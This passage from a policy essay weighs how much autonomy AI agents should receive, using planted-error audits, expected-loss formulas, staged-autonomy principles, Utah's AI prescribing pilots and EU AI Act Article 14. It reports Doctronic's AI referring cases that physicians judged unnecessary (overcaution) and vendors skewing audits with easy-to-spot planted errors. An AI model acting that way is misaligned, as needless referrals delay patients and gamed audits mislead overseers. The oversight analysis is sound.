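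A vendor that wanted a better figure could plant errors that are easy to notice, such as a $9,000 payment to a stranger, rather than subtle ones, such as a booking on the wrong Saturday. Someone outside the company should therefore choose the errors, preferably from real incidents.

Randomly assigning new users a default level of autonomy would take little extra work, because a vendor has to give them some setting anyway, but it wouldn't show which default serves them better. A vendor can also bias the result by making it easier to switch in one direction than the other. If auditors also counted mistakes in both groups, the experiment would test the autonomy levels themselves.

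*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such measurements to test a bank's claims about its agents. The bank would state how much autonomy an agent has, where it works, what it may do and which controls limit it, then gather evidence for that exact claim. If the bank said that staff approved every important action but the logs showed them approving actions by reflex, the claim would fail. A claim would also fail if the agent performed well on average but failed a minimum safety test. The evidence could come from the bank's own documents, from tests on the live system or, at the highest level, from an independent assessor running those tests.

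A new model, an extra tool or wider access could void the claim. This is sensible, since a user's experience with last month's agent may be a poor guide to this month's, but it creates a lot of work. Hsu and colleagues note that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. They suggest testing the limits that such a platform imposes on every agent and letting each agent's claim build on that result. Their proposal is a working draft, and there is no evidence yet that banks following it would have fewer accidents.

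### What other people lose

Incident reports are an easy way to gather evidence of harm to outsiders, but they cover only harm that somebody noticed and traced to an agent. They also give companies a reason not to investigate complaints. If two companies' agents cause the same amount of damage, the company that investigates will report more of it and look worse. Regulators can reduce this problem by taking reports directly from victims and by requiring companies to disclose how many actions their agents took, just as comparing robotaxi safety requires counting miles driven as well as crashes.

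An audit could find harm that nobody reported. Auditors might draw 1,000 random messages that agents sent to outsiders and 1,000 that humans wrote, then ask the recipients whether each was accurate and whether it caused them any trouble. This would provide a human error rate to compare with the agents' rate, which is currently missing. It would cost far more than reading the vendor's logs, and many recipients wouldn't reply. Because recipients never agreed to share their correspondence, the sender could forward the questionnaire and auditors could see only the answers. A separate sample of deleted messages would help find people whose enquiries never got a reply.

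To detect a collective trap, researchers could adapt the method used to measure how much money students would want for quitting TikTok. They would ask each photographer how much she would want for going back to approving replies if her rivals did not, and how much she would pay for all of them to go back too. The offers would involve real money and a real chance that the whole group would switch. Researchers would also need to ask couples how much they value quick answers. Organising the switch would be hard, and rivals who agree to slow down together may face problems under competition law.

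### A higher bar for harm that is hard to undo

Nobody will run all these studies for every task, and for many tasks nobody needs to. Let p be the probability that more autonomy does more good than harm, G the gain if it does, and H the loss if it doesn't. Allowing it is worthwhile on average when

pG > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(G + H)

If the possible loss from allowing more autonomy equals the possible gain, being more than 50% sure of the gain is enough. If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the regulator should be more than 90% sure, and if it is a ninth as large, more than 10% is enough.

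H covers only the harm done before somebody finds and repairs the error, so it depends on how easily the error can be detected and reversed, as well as how severe it is. Suppose a programmer's agent gets 1% of its edits wrong, but her project is under version control, which keeps every earlier version of each file. If the agent makes 20 edits before her tests run and each bad edit costs $5 to undo, the expected loss is 0.01 × 20 × $5, or $1. Another agent has the same error rate, but it makes payments. If it makes 90 payments of $400 before its user reads her bank statement, and she recovers a quarter of each wrong payment, the expected loss is 0.01 × 90 × $300, or $270.

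| | Editing code under version control | Sending money |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | One command restores the old version | The bank or the recipient has to cooperate, and may not |
| Worst likely loss | Some hours of work | Everything the agent can spend |
| Who is exposed | The programmer and her team | The user, and anyone waiting for the money |
| How errors come to light | Tests fail within minutes | Somebody checks a statement or complains weeks later |
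| Reasonable evidence | The programmer's own experience | A measured error rate, a spending limit that works and proof that people read payment prompts |

The same kind of action can be low-risk in one case and high-risk in another. Once a company releases new code, restoring the old version doesn't compensate customers whose data the new code lost, and a $5 payment to a regular supplier may be safer than a change to payroll software. Rules should therefore depend on the harm an error could do, not on which tool the agent uses.

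Who is exposed matters too, because a user can accept a bet for herself that a regulator would refuse, but not for her clients.

### Earning autonomy in stages

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and universities. One of its principles for managing agents is that people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. As agents prove reliable, people can relax the approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers would supply performance data, the organisations using an agent would set the conditions for expanding or restricting its autonomy, and outside evaluators would check that the agent met those conditions.

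This reverses the argument from uptake, because an agent gets more autonomy by making few errors, not by gaining users who have stopped checking its work. But the consensus isn't binding and doesn't set acceptable error rates. It mostly collects existing practices and doesn't test whether staged autonomy prevents harm. It also acknowledges that agents can satisfy every principle and still harm uninvolved people.

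On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI assesses adults with mild to moderate acne and prescribes creams and gels. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of the pilot.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
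| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so physicians will review every case until at least late December.

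Autonomy can also shrink. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The AI must also refuse or refer certain patients, including anyone who is pregnant, and missing even one such patient blocks promotion.

The company supplies Nolla's monthly reports, but the state also uses independent auditors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows them to see individual cases only after the company has removed identifying details. This protects patients' privacy but makes it hard for an auditor to ask a patient whether the cream worked.

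### What 100 patients can show

Physicians could see 100 good prescriptions in a row from an AI that seriously harms one patient in 50. If none of the first 100 prescriptions causes serious harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm is below about 3%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

| Cases with no harm | Highest rate of harm still plausible | Chance of a clean record if one patient in 1,000 suffers harm |
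|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the test cases resembled real patients and the AI made no dangerous mistakes, those tests are much stronger evidence about rare harm than the pilot's first two stages.

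The pilot is better at detecting ordinary bad judgement. If physicians would agree with the AI only 90% of the time in the long run, the AI has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. The monthly sample also finds problems eventually, provided the reviewing physician recognises them. If there are 2,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 causes unreported harm, a 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including a harmful case in any given month, but a 92% chance over a year.

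Most of the protection against rare disasters therefore comes from the limits on what the AI may prescribe. It can't prescribe any pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The same 100 cases would be a poor basis for letting an agent manage a bank account, because sending 3% of payments to the wrong person would be unacceptable, even if a 3% rate of irritated skin might be tolerable.

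In Utah's earlier pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97% of all the recommended renewals. Nolla's 95% threshold lies between those figures, so an AI with Doctronic's record could pass or fail depending on whether the second physician's approval counts.

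The state has already tightened one of the tests Doctronic must pass. Originally, Doctronic could seek less supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. With 191 drugs on its list, that was an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug. Now the company needs 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Patients probably find Doctronic convenient. But after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses that satisfied customers would be unlikely to discover.

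### When a duty to approve does harm

Staged autonomy starts with human approval, which helps only if the humans catch errors. In the earlier made-up example, mandatory approval lost $9.30 a task when fatigued users caught only 10% of failures, compared with $7 without approval. If users catch a share s of failures, the net result is the $10 of time saved, less $4 for approving and whatever remains of the $17 in failure costs:

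$10 − $4 − $17(1 − s) = $17s − $11

Approval does better than full autonomy once users' catch rate reaches about 24%. At a catch rate of 60%, roughly that of the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment, approval would still lose 80 cents a task.

These figures count against universal approval, but they don't favour full autonomy, which also loses money. If those were the only two options, it would be best not to use agents for the task.

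There are usually other options, such as asking users to approve only the riskiest tasks. Suppose the riskiest tenth of tasks cause 80% of the failure costs, and users asked about only those tasks catch 70% of the failures in them. Approval would then cost an average of 40 cents a task and prevent 56% of the losses, for a net gain of $2.12. Picking the right tenth is difficult. Letting users write their own rules may not solve this, since Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so left most decisions for later. In another group, where a model reviewed each action, protection was only about six percentage points weaker than with human approval. An automated check isn't affected by fatigue, but it can miss the same kind of error every time.

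Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article generally does not require a human to approve every action, so it is compatible with Anthropic's advice against mandating such approval.

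The duty covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that filters job applications would probably fall under it, but the photographer's email agent would not. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force delayed the duty for these stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The law firm Cooley attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, which companies needed in order to know how to demonstrate compliance.

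Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. A company could give a tired employee a stop button and hundreds of decisions to review an hour, then argue that it had provided oversight. Regulators could make that argument harder to defend by asking for the results of tests that plant errors and measure how many the employee catches.

### The burden of proof and the cost of waiting

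When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun, and in April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that even a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That review is a good reason to let the first stage continue, because patients had roughly the protection they would have had anyway, but it doesn't justify removing the physicians later.

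Developers should bear the burden of proving safety where errors are severe, hard to undo or likely to hurt outsiders. They hold the logs and profit from the product, so they can usually test it more cheaply than anyone else. If the law treated missing evidence as evidence of safety, developers would have a reason not to test. Eric Bressman, a physician quoted by TechTarget, makes a similar case for licensing medical AI, since human clinicians have to meet common standards before they practise.

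When an agent's work is reversible and affects only the user, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict it. For example, people shouldn't need a trial before letting an agent rename their own files. Requiring proof of safety in every case would also favour large companies, because a small developer can't pay for 80,000 hours of checking. Shared tests and supervised pilots would reduce that disadvantage.

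Delaying autonomy has drawbacks too. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, pointed to long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers when he explained the acne pilot to KSL. In Doctronic's results, the AI referred 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals too cautious, so about 9% of all patients may have waited for a review they didn't need. TechTarget quotes the state as saying that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

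Whether to test first depends on how the possible losses compare with the possible benefits. Suppose more autonomy would bring $10 million a year in benefits if it works and $30 million a year in losses if it doesn't, and any harm would become obvious after a year. A regulator who thinks it 70% likely to work expects to lose $2 million in the first year by allowing it at once (0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $30 million). If she waits for a reliable three-month trial and allows it only if it works, she expects to gain about $5.3 million over the remaining nine months (0.7 × $7.5 million), before paying for the trial. Waiting is better unless she is more than 92% sure it will work. If the possible loss were only $3 million a year, she should skip the trial once she was about 55% sure.

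A pilot also needs an end date, or a temporary exception can become permanent without anyone justifying it. Utah's agreements last up to 12 months, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without facing the original level of scrutiny (reported by TechTarget). Nolla's medical adviser already hopes to treat patients as young as 13. Results from adults would be relevant, but the state should still ask for evidence from teenagers.
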